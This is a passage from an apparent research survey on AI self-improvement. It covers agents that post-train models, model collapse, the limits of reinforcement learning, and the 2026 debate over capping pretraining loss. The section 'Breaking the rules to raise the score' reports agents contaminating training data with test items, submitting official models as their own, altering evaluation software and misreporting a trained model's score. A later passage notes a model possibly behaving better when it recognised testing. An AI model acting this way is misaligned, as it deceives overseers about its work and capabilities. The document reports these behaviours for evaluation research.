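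Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. The base models often failed because they gave their answers in the wrong format. They scored 8.5% on the science test, where random guessing would give 25%. When Rank and colleagues showed the base models a few worked examples, without any training, their overall score rose from 7.5 to 18.1. That accounts for about two thirds of Opus 4.6's gain. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers, and the later agents have passed that score. The researchers thought approaching the official scores would probably require harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or learning from a stronger model.

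The comparison with the official versions also favours the agents in one respect, because an agent trains a separate model for each test, while developers train a single model for many uses. This helps to explain why agents beat the official versions at function calling. But the agents get only ten hours on one processor, while a developer may use thousands of processor-hours.

### Breaking the rules to raise the score

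Rank and colleagues found 23 cases of suspected contamination, where test material had got into the training data, across five of the agents they audited. Twelve of these came from Opus 4.6, in 84 runs. In one case, it copied programming problems from the test and renamed the functions but kept the logic the same. Another agent, MiniMax M2.5, loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times so that the model would memorise them. Kimi K2.5 failed several times to train a model and then submitted the official version as its own work.

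Not all the violations looked deliberate. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the function-calling test, but a public website had labelled those questions as training data. In another run, the same agent noted after two and a half hours that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with an outside model, but did so about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the model could see.

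They also suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most violations. The evidence is mixed, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no violations. The checks also affect what the scores mean, because a run caught cheating receives the base model's score, which lowers the agent's average, while any cheating that the judge misses raises it.

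The problem continued with a newer model, Claude Fable 5. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined six of its runs, some of which involved contaminated data or changes to the official evaluation software. In one run on competition mathematics, the agent reported that the model it had trained solved 13% of the problems, but that model solved none in the official evaluation.

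When an agent reports that a possible successor has improved, the developer therefore needs a test that the agent can neither read nor change.

### Agents that stick to their first plan

Lim and colleagues also analysed 1,338 PostTrainBench runs to study how agents spend their ten hours. They separated strategy, which covers the training method, data source and training stages, from execution, which covers everything else, such as fixing bugs and adjusting settings.

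If an agent keeps its first strategy throughout, the distance between its result and the best possible one has two parts:

V* − V = [V* − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − V]

V is the agent's best score, V*(s₁) is the best score anyone could reach with the agent's first strategy s₁, and V* is the best score possible with any strategy. Better execution can shrink only the gap between V and V*(s₁), so the agent has to change its strategy to shrink the gap between V*(s₁) and V*.

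Agents rarely changed strategy between training runs, doing so in only 74 of 3,557 consecutive pairs (2.1%). The initial strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, usually began by fine-tuning all the weights, while OpenAI's Codex usually began by training only a small set of adjustable weights. Even on competition mathematics, where final scores stayed close to zero, the agents seldom tried a different approach.

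Lim and colleagues then tried to find out what was missing, using Opus 4.6 as an agent to train a model with 1.7 billion weights. They gave the agent a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that evaluated its work. With these additions, the agent closed 75% of the gap to the official version on three tests, up from 49%. But it still stuck to its strategy. In three runs the researchers examined closely, it followed all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On the programming test, it wrote the code for reinforcement learning but never ran it.

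On the hardest test, competition mathematics, using about 14 million more tokens produced only one more correct answer, which could have been due to chance.

A short instruction from a person made a bigger difference. The researchers returned to the middle of three completed runs and told the agent to switch to a particular strategy and carry it out in the remaining time. They also tried asking it to reconsider its strategy without suggesting another.

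| Test | Agent continues on its own | Asked to reconsider | Told which strategy to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.8% | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| HumanEval | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

Each time the agent was asked to reconsider, it decided to keep fine-tuning on examples, even though it could successfully switch to reinforcement learning, the better strategy, when told to. This evidence comes from only one run per test, and the researchers picked the alternative strategies after seeing the original results. The difference in mathematics is also too small to mean much.

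This weakness may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. The TrainExplorer scaffold first searches a library of more than 300 research papers for possible strategies, then changes one part of the training process at a time to show which changes help. With GLM-5.2 as the underlying model, TrainExplorer switched strategy from one training run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the same model in Claude Code. Its overall score was 39.0, and Claude Code's was 31.7. In an experiment on one base model, removing TrainExplorer's planning stage lowered the score from 37.8 to 32.5.

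In *TrainExplorer*, people designed the scaffold and chose how to build the library, so the paper doesn't show that an agent can overcome this weakness without help. But it does show that a tester who watched GLM-5.2 work in Claude Code would have underestimated how well the same weights could train other models.

### How much of the research an agent does

The experiments by Lim and colleagues also show why it is hard to say how much AI research is now done by agents. In the guided GSM8K run, the agent wrote the code, ran the training and checked the results. A person contributed one instruction, and the final score was 17 points higher than when the agent continued alone. The agent did almost everything if we count lines of code or hours of work, but those counts leave out that the most important decision came from the person.

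Two agents can get the same final score when one chose a good strategy because it suits the task and the other used that strategy by default. The second agent might fail on the next task. Lim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting, alongside the final score, how often agents change strategy, how often they accept advice to do so, and how much they would gain by switching halfway through.

Even these measures don't show how much faster research becomes. If people still have to choose the important experiments, or if a laboratory has too few processors to run them, automating the programming may save less time than programming's share of the work suggests. An agent could also speed up research considerably by letting the same people test many more ideas, even if it makes few of the decisions.

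### From a better agent to a stronger successor

A developer could forbid an agent from reading or editing its own weights and still use it to help build the model that replaces it. The agent might write training problems, repair the training software or choose between experimental results, which the developer then uses to train the new model. The agent's own weights never change, but the model people use next year has different weights from the one that was tested.

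In the notation used earlier, the successor's weights belong to the reachable set R(w₀, A, B) if the agent's access and budget allow it to produce them. An agent that is banned from editing itself can still produce those weights by training a separate model. If people have to approve the training run, the agent can't do this alone, but its work may still make the successor better or get it finished sooner.

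The experiments so far cover only parts of the process. The models in PostTrainBench had at most 4 billion weights, and their official versions remained better overall than the ones the agents trained, so an agent that can train these models might not be able to improve one as capable as itself. Larger training runs need far more computing power and make mistakes more expensive. AIDE² improved an agent's ability to do research, and PostTrainBench measured agents' ability to train models, but neither tested whether a self-improved agent could train a stronger successor.

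The two abilities could reinforce each other, however. TrainExplorer shows that a better scaffold can make the same model better at training other models, and the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² show that agents can improve scaffolds. If an agent's improved scaffold helps a laboratory train a stronger model, that model may write a better scaffold for the next round. The first agent might contribute only a file of training data or a script, which somebody later uses in a training run that the agent could not start itself.

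## Does self-improvement run out?

Many of the loops described so far slowed down after a few rounds, and some began making the system worse. If testers could calculate in advance where a loop would stop, they could add the largest possible gain to the measured score and plan for the total. A capability measurement would then stay useful even for a system that can train itself. Researchers have given several reasons to expect a ceiling, but a ceiling helps evaluators only if it applies to the loops people actually run and someone can calculate how high it is.

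### Training on unfiltered output

Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety in a chain of models, each trained on text the previous one wrote. Rare cases disappear first. Suppose a model writes 1,000 documents per round, and on average one of them describes a certain rare disease. The chance that a round contains no such document is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens and the next model exactly copies the frequencies in its training documents, neither it nor its successors will ever mention the disease. Larger samples only move the problem to rarer cases. With 10,000 documents, a disease that appears in one of every 10,000 also has about a 37% chance of vanishing.

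Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give the general rule for this kind of copying. Let V be the chance that two random outputs differ, and N the number of samples per round. Then, on average,

V(next model) = (1 − 1/N) · V(current model)

If each round only copies 1,000 random samples from the previous round, about 37% of the original variety remains after 1,000 rounds. A neural network generalises from its examples, so it may lose variety at a different rate.

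The problem became widely known in 2024, when Shumailov and colleagues published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* in the journal Nature. Later theory put figures on it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) considers a chain of simple statistical models in which synthetic data replace all the real data. After T rounds, the expected distance from the original distribution is at least

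1 − exp(−T²d / (128πn))

where d is the effective number of dimensions and n is the minimum sample size. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With 100 dimensions and a million samples, it reaches one half after about 1,700 rounds. But a model that improves also moves away from its original distribution, so the formula doesn't limit capability. It also stops applying if the developer keeps some of the real data.

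*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared accumulating data with replacing them in each round. When data accumulate, every model trains on the original data plus everything earlier models wrote. The paper concludes that this prevents collapse rather than just delaying it. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) explains why this works for a range of statistical models. As the collection grows, each round has less influence, and the errors add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on. This sum never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times that of a model trained on the real data alone.

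*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that synthetic data generally do lasting harm unless their share of the training data shrinks to zero, and that the harm is greater for larger models if the synthetic data differ significantly from real data. It compares mixed data with the same total amount of real data, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. This result is compatible with accumulation keeping errors bounded, because a model's errors can be bounded and still be larger than if it had been trained on an equal amount of real data.

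The real data don't have to keep a fixed share of the total, as *Position* (2025) points out. In a simple model from Zenil and colleagues, let αₜ be the share of real data in round t. After t rounds, the fraction of the initial error that remains is

βₜ = (1 − α₀)(1 − α₁) … (1 − αₜ₋₁)

If successive rounds correct 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the remaining error, only 1% of the original error is left after 99 rounds. If they correct 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of it remains forever. The result depends on how much correction builds up over all the rounds. A developer, or an AI system with access to the original files, can therefore prevent the worst of model collapse by keeping those files.

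### Self-training without a verifier

Much of the early evidence for collapse came from very small models. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) used two larger models, the OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights, whose developers had published the original training text. In each round, a model generated a billion tokens, then trained on them. It started each text either from nothing or from 3 or 64 tokens of the original training text.

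Perplexity is e raised to the pretraining loss, so lower is again better. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

| | 7 billion: score | 7 billion: perplexity | 13 billion: score | 13 billion: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9 | 11.0 | 65.3 | 9.6 |
| Three rounds, starting from nothing | 58.6 | 11.8 | 63.6 | 10.2 |
| Three rounds, starting from 3 tokens | 58.4 | 12.0 | 63.1 | 10.1 |
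| Three rounds, starting from 64 tokens | 59.0 | 12.0 | 63.6 | 10.1 |

The models got worse under every condition, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points. To check that the training settings weren't to blame, Nakamura and colleagues ran one round with real text from OLMo-2's second training stage. The smaller model scored 60.6 after training on this text and 59.7 after training on its own text, while the larger one scored 65.3 and 64.5. GPT-4o rated the original corpus above text the smaller model had written from scratch in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third. Scores didn't vary consistently with the variety of the text, so poor quality is a better explanation here than lost variety.

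Filtering didn't help either. Nakamura and colleagues had the smaller model write three times as much text, then kept a third of it based on how predictable the model found it. The best version scored 59.9, the same as the original model. But predictable text can still be false, and the experiment had no step for rejecting false statements.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the gains from successful self-training come from pipelines that people design, which "inject external intelligence" into the loop. This is a fair description of STaR, where people supplied the answer list. But this limit isn't permanent, because the agents in PostTrainBench already write training pipelines themselves.

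*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) separates the effect of synthetic data from the effect of further training more thoroughly. The researchers ran two chains of five generations from the same starting model. In one chain, each model trained only on its predecessor's output. In the other, the control, each trained on the same amount of fresh real text. They did this with Pythia-160M (160 million weights) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). By the fifth generation, the self-trained chain's perplexity on unseen real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

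Pythia also got worse in the real-text control, with perplexity rising from 23 to about 30. Without that control, readers would have blamed self-training for all the damage. Gupte and colleagues ran each chain only once, so the exact ratios are uncertain. They also never mixed real and synthetic data, so the ratios don't apply to a loop that keeps its old data.

They also tested sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Autoencoders built for the original model fitted each later generation of Pythia less well. Retraining them restored most of the fit, but individual features in Pythia remained less informative. Self-training can therefore make the tools for inspecting a model outdated even when it makes the model less capable.

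### New abilities or more reliable ones

Loops with a verifier avoid this kind of decline, but they might still have a ceiling. Reinforcement learning may only make a model more likely to give answers it could already give. If so, testers could estimate the ceiling by giving the original model many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts.

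*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, across several model families, sizes and algorithms. The trained models did better when allowed one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up, and sometimes overtook them, when allowed many attempts. The paper concludes that all the reasoning paths in the trained models were already present in the base models.

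For example, suppose the original model solves one of two problems in 20% of attempts and the other in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why standard training behaves this way. The model learns nothing from problems it never solves, and it can lose rare solutions as training favours the common ones. But the paper also reports that a curriculum, which introduces tasks in a planned order, can enable the model to solve previously unsolved problems in the same number of attempts. GPT-J similarly learned long sums by practising on short ones.

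The 200-round theorem prover beat a baseline that only drew many attempts from the original model, which also suggests that longer training can produce abilities that simple sampling can't reach. So the 2025 result is good evidence about the standard method over an ordinary training run, but it doesn't show that the original model's pass@k limits every method.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a way to tell the two effects apart. They call the behaviours that a model can practically produce within a given budget its accessible support. Training that makes these behaviours more likely is elicitation, and training that adds to them is creation. They divide cases into four groups:

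- The model already produces the behaviour regularly, and training makes it more consistent.
- The behaviour is rare but appears if the model makes enough attempts, and training makes it common.
- The behaviour depends on a long series of unlikely steps, so the model needs search, tools or rewards for partial progress to reach it.
- The model never produces the behaviour, so it needs new information or a different learning process.

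Elicitation alone can produce sudden gains. Many reinforcement learning methods penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. Let β be the strength of that penalty and p the original probability of a right answer. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the best result of training is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

If p is 0.1%, training raises it to only 0.7% when β is 0.5, to 13% when β is 0.2, and to 96% when β is 0.1. If p is exactly zero, it stays at zero whatever the penalty.

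A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so what counts as accessible depends on the sampling budget. Li and Liu say that accessible support has no single correct estimate, because it also depends on the base model, the sampling method and how testers judge success.

Whether training creates a new ability or only makes an existing one more reliable can also depend on the size of the task. Suppose a task has 200 independent steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task less than once in a billion attempts. If training raises its accuracy per step to 99%, it succeeds 13% of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at each step, but it has also created an ability to complete the whole task that no practical number of attempts would have revealed before.

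### Loops without outside information

Zenil and colleagues offer a more general argument against unlimited self-improvement. It has two premises:

- Each new model trains only to reproduce the output of the one before it.
- The outside information that could correct the models disappears, or its total influence stays limited.

Let Q be the probability distribution of the old model's output and R that of the new model's. The new model's average loss on the old model's text is

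H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of the old model's output, which training cannot change. D(Q‖R) measures the difference between the two distributions and is zero only if they are the same, so perfect training produces an exact copy of the old model. If training is imperfect, the new model is different, but nothing in the process makes it likely to be better. Zenil and colleagues conclude that a closed loop of this kind has no built-in tendency to improve and cannot drive an intelligence explosion.

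The argument is sound for the loop it describes, and the OLMo-2 experiment comes close to that loop. But filtering the output makes the first premise false, because a model trained only on the correct answers learns from better data than the old model's unfiltered output.

Most of the successful loops in this field also break the second premise. STaR had an answer list, and the Darwin Gödel Machine had programming tests. Zenil and colleagues accept that systems can improve this way while generating nearly all their own data. Their examples are a program that plays Go against itself under fixed rules and a model that writes proofs for a proof checker. A laboratory experiment goes further, because its result can give the system information about the world that wasn't in its data.

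R-Zero and majority voting are closer to closed loops. Both improved models at first, because judging an answer is sometimes easier than producing one, but performance later declined in R-Zero and the DAPO run.

In their paper's subtitle, Zenil and colleagues claim that self-improvement and the singularity "are not near" without symbolic model synthesis, by which they mean building and testing explicit models such as programs, equations and formal rules. A neural network that does this counts, and they say that the developers of Fable and Astra have already adopted such methods. Their claim therefore does not apply to the systems that would worry an evaluator most.

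Mathematics offers the strongest evidence against the idea that self-improvement stops near the level of its human-written data. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that both proofs came with versions for the proof checker Lean.

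These proofs don't conflict with information theory. A rule called the data-processing inequality says that a system can't gain information about something outside it just by processing the data it already has. But a theorem follows from its axioms, so in that sense the information was always there. Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference with an object hidden in one of n positions. A searcher who has checked b of them has gained, on average,

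log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b)

bits of information. With eight positions, this is 0 bits at the start, 2 bits after four checks and 3 bits after seven. The contents of the positions never change, but more computation makes more of the information usable. In mathematics, the ceiling set by the data-processing inequality includes everything that follows from the axioms, which is no practical limit.

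The proofs show that a model can go beyond any solution people had written down, provided that someone or something can check the result. In subjects where the facts come from experiments, a system has to wait for those experiments, which could limit how fast it improves. The proofs alone don't show how much the models gained from training on their own output.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a different kind of limit. It suggests that lasting self-improvement requires a system to have access to a sufficiently complete description of itself, and that current models lack one. This might explain why so many self-improvement loops level off. But the theory has no single measure of how complete the description is, so an evaluator can't tell how far a model is from the threshold.

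### Computing power and experiments

Even a loop with an excellent verifier has to run on real machines. Chen and colleagues list computing power alongside outside information and model collapse as the constraints on open-ended self-improvement. If AI speeds up only some parts of research, the rest soon takes up most of the time. Let f be the share of research time that AI can't shorten, such as waiting for experiments to finish, and let s be the speedup for everything else. Research as a whole then becomes faster by a factor of

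1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If f, the share of research time that AI does not speed up, is 30% and AI does the rest ten times faster, research goes 2.7 times as fast. Even if the rest took no time, research would go only 3.3 times as fast.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects many kinds of friction to have this effect. *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026) describes the assumptions behind recursive self-improvement, including that each generation of models brings larger gains than the last and that the loop doesn't lose efficiency. Lambert expects models to become central to AI development but to meet more "loss and repetition" as companies add agents and computing power, so progress would look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. In *Where I stand on RSI* (September 2026), Lambert accepted that OpenAI and Anthropic were using thousands of agents at once to improve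 their work, but thought that the culture around these companies exaggerated the risks.

The philosopher David Thorstad is also sceptical. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that predictions of explosive growth rest on assumptions without enough support. This is a good reason not to assume an explosion will happen, but it doesn't give evaluators a maximum capability level to plan around. Lambert's straight line doesn't either, because a rising straight line eventually passes any fixed level.

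The main reply to the argument from computing power is that research can become more efficient. A compute multiplier is an improvement that gets the same result from less computation. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its multipliers "stack" and that Claude will eventually discover new ones by itself. If the gains multiply, four improvements of 1.5 times each would make the same processors about five times as productive. AI may also choose experiments better. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts on a set of research tasks. In the formula above, fewer wasted experiments would reduce f.

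Some evidence suggests that the pace has already changed. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report on Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the company's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in about two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the report and withheld the most useful evidence from publication. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) adds that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in showing rapid progress.

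If METR's estimate is right, a shortage of computing power had not yet stopped AI from speeding up research at Anthropic. But a single doubling doesn't show that the gains compound. A company that gives its staff a much better tool may double its pace once and then continue at the new speed. A shortage of computing power slows a system's improvement without limiting how capable it can eventually become.

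### Estimating where a loop will stop

When theory gives no ceiling, a tester might try to extrapolate one from the first few rounds. Suppose each round's gain is r times the gain before it. If the first gain is g and r is less than 1, the gains add up to

g / (1 − r)

In the self-rewarding experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The gains were 5.5 and 5.0 points, so r, the ratio of each gain to the one before it, is about 0.91. If r stays constant, the win rate should level off near 70%. If the last measurement had been 19.9%, r would be about 0.82 and the predicted ceiling would be 40%. A difference of half a point, well within the error of most such tests, lowers the predicted ceiling by almost half. If r is 1 or more, the calculation gives no ceiling.

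Bailey and colleagues found with their theorem prover that long runs give steadier estimates of the limit on improvement. But each estimate requires many rounds and applies to only one method. Their system, for example, had a higher estimated limit than ordinary reinforcement learning on the same base model.

Before the loop has run, evaluators cannot use any of these arguments to calculate where improvement will stop. The fitted curve and the original model's pass@k come closest, and they can help predict the limit for a system that has to keep the same training method, verifier and base model. A system that can change any of these may pass the predicted limit, and nobody yet knows how to calculate by how much.

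## Does a measured limit mean anything once a system can train itself?

Even without knowing a system's ceiling, evaluators can ask how long a measured limit will hold. The answer depends on how fast the system is improving, so they need a way to measure improvement. In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about whether pretraining loss was a good enough measure.

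### A limit based on pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss measurements for the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the calculation starts with the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text. If pᵢ is that probability for token i and the text has N tokens, the loss is

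L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Undoing the logarithm gives e^(−L), the typical probability of the correct next token. OpenAI's figures fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the typical probability rose from 37% to 47%. An unreleased model from November reached 0.732, or 48%. The models at either end of this range differ greatly in what they can do, even though their typical probabilities are only about 11 percentage points apart.

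Pachocki's main reason for using loss is that new and surprising abilities mostly come from progress in predicting text. A fall in loss may therefore indicate abilities that nobody has thought to test, while a hacking test detects only hacking skill. Loss is also less likely to saturate than an ordinary benchmark, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research behind the model.

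In his essay, Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as finding a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

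One practical difficulty is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and −ln p adds up to 900 over the whole passage for both. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6, so the second appears much closer to any fixed limit.

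Defenders of the proposal replied that adjusting for this is easy, and they are probably right. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same score. The companies would also have to measure loss on the same text, but OpenAI measured it on its own private code.

### The acceleration of 2026

METR's analysis of the OpenAI data gives an idea of how soon a limit based on loss might matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss figures for OpenAI's models, excluding the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for the speed-up was about 4 to 10 times, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press account of the dispute.

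Getting from 0.732 to 0.70, the upper end of the range Pachocki is worried about, would take OpenAI about a year and a half at the older rate and about two and a half months at the newer rate.

Whether the newer rate will last depends on its cause. AI systems now do much of the research at these companies, so the change could be an early sign of recursive self-improvement. gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, ordinary human research had accumulated while pretraining was the bottleneck, and OpenAI had spare computing power to use once that was fixed. The pace should fall again when OpenAI has used up the backlog.

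The measurements may also be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact, but doubts that it is. OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of text. Newer models also train more heavily on code, which could exaggerate their progress at predicting code.

Capability scores did not accelerate as much. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on a common scale of difficulty, so a model can be scored even if it has taken only some of the tests. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that the best models' scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.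 That change came at about the time companies turned to reinforcement learning for reasoning, nearly two years before the break in OpenAI's loss data.

On 5 December, METR proposed that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This would fit McFadyen and colleagues' finding that newer models typically benefit most from large token budgets, but METR presents it only as a hypothesis.

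### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but described three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Loss doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index.

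| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Mowshowitz also notes that loss hardly changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were nearly three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training.

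Kaplan also objects that companies could easily inflate their measured loss. A developer might change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train the model to do something other than predict the next token. Either could raise the loss without making the finished product worse. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so a higher number would hardly hurt the developer. Making a model look worse on an index of useful abilities, however, would require selling a worse product or lying about its results.

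Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that always gave the letter Z zero probability would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z, but could still be highly capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from legitimate research decisions.

Kaplan also argues that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models and more intensive reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a scoring flaw in one can teach a model to pursue scores instead of doing the task properly. Kaplan's evidence comes from four Claude models of different sizes that went through the same training after pretraining. In an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower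 is better, they scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from smallest to largest.

This evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly concedes. It covers only four models, and the largest was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may simply have behaved better under observation. Stronger base models can also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. The objection about reinforcement learning is much better supported by measured differences of up to 22 points between models with almost the same loss.

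Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding other measurements:

- general capability after all training, using an index such as ECI
- internal tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that work still involves people

Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees', so they could test unreleased models. Developers might also wait a number of days before using a new model for capabilities research, to leave time for testing.

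For a system that can train itself, the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 matters more than the choice of metric. Someone who measured GPT-4o's loss in 2024 and treated it as a limit on what training could produce would have missed most of what reinforcement learning soon added.

### How much progress a fixed loss allows

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tests how much a loss limit would slow progress, using 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for differences in how models split text.

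Among models with the same loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast as overall progress. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead of code, which makes it less likely that the focus on code explains OpenAI's curve.

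If the same relationship held at the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov cautions that it might not hold, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to shift their effort to later training. Capability at a fixed loss could then rise faster than it has in the past.

Larsen and colleagues think current base models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, but they still support a cap as a first step. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim's post, objects to limiting which models companies may create and would rather limit computing power or delay the use of new models.

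### Estimating what later training could add

An evaluator who can't measure reachable capability directly can try to estimate it, most simply by fine-tuning a copy of the model during the test. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could use such fine-tuning to uncover abilities that a company had hidden.

Fine-tuning gives a lower bound on a system's capability, because testers can use only the training methods they know and have time to try. A system that invents a better method can exceed their result with the same starting weights and budget. Lim and colleagues found that a single instruction to change strategy raised an agent's result on grade-school mathematics by 17 points, so testers can miss a great deal of capability even when the better method is well known.

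Testers usually allow for later gains by adding a safety margin to the measured score and treating the total as the capability they have to plan for. They normally have to base the margin's size on how much later training has added in the past. Someone who had seen only the step from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.6 Sonnet might have allowed 3 points for further training at the same loss, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points above Claude 3.5. A margin based on past gains covers familiar kinds of improvement but can be much too small when the method changes.

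*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more systematic estimate, based on results from thousands of models, of the score developers can expect to reach after all training, given the computing power used in pretraining. It combines about 5,000 existing evaluations with about 2,000 new ones, on six benchmarks.

For each benchmark, they estimated a boundary that 98% of models with a given pretraining budget should not exceed. They left the top 2% above the line because a few extreme results could otherwise determine it. If C is the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining and z = log₁₀ C, the boundary has the form

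q(z) = y₀ + H · σ(b + kz)

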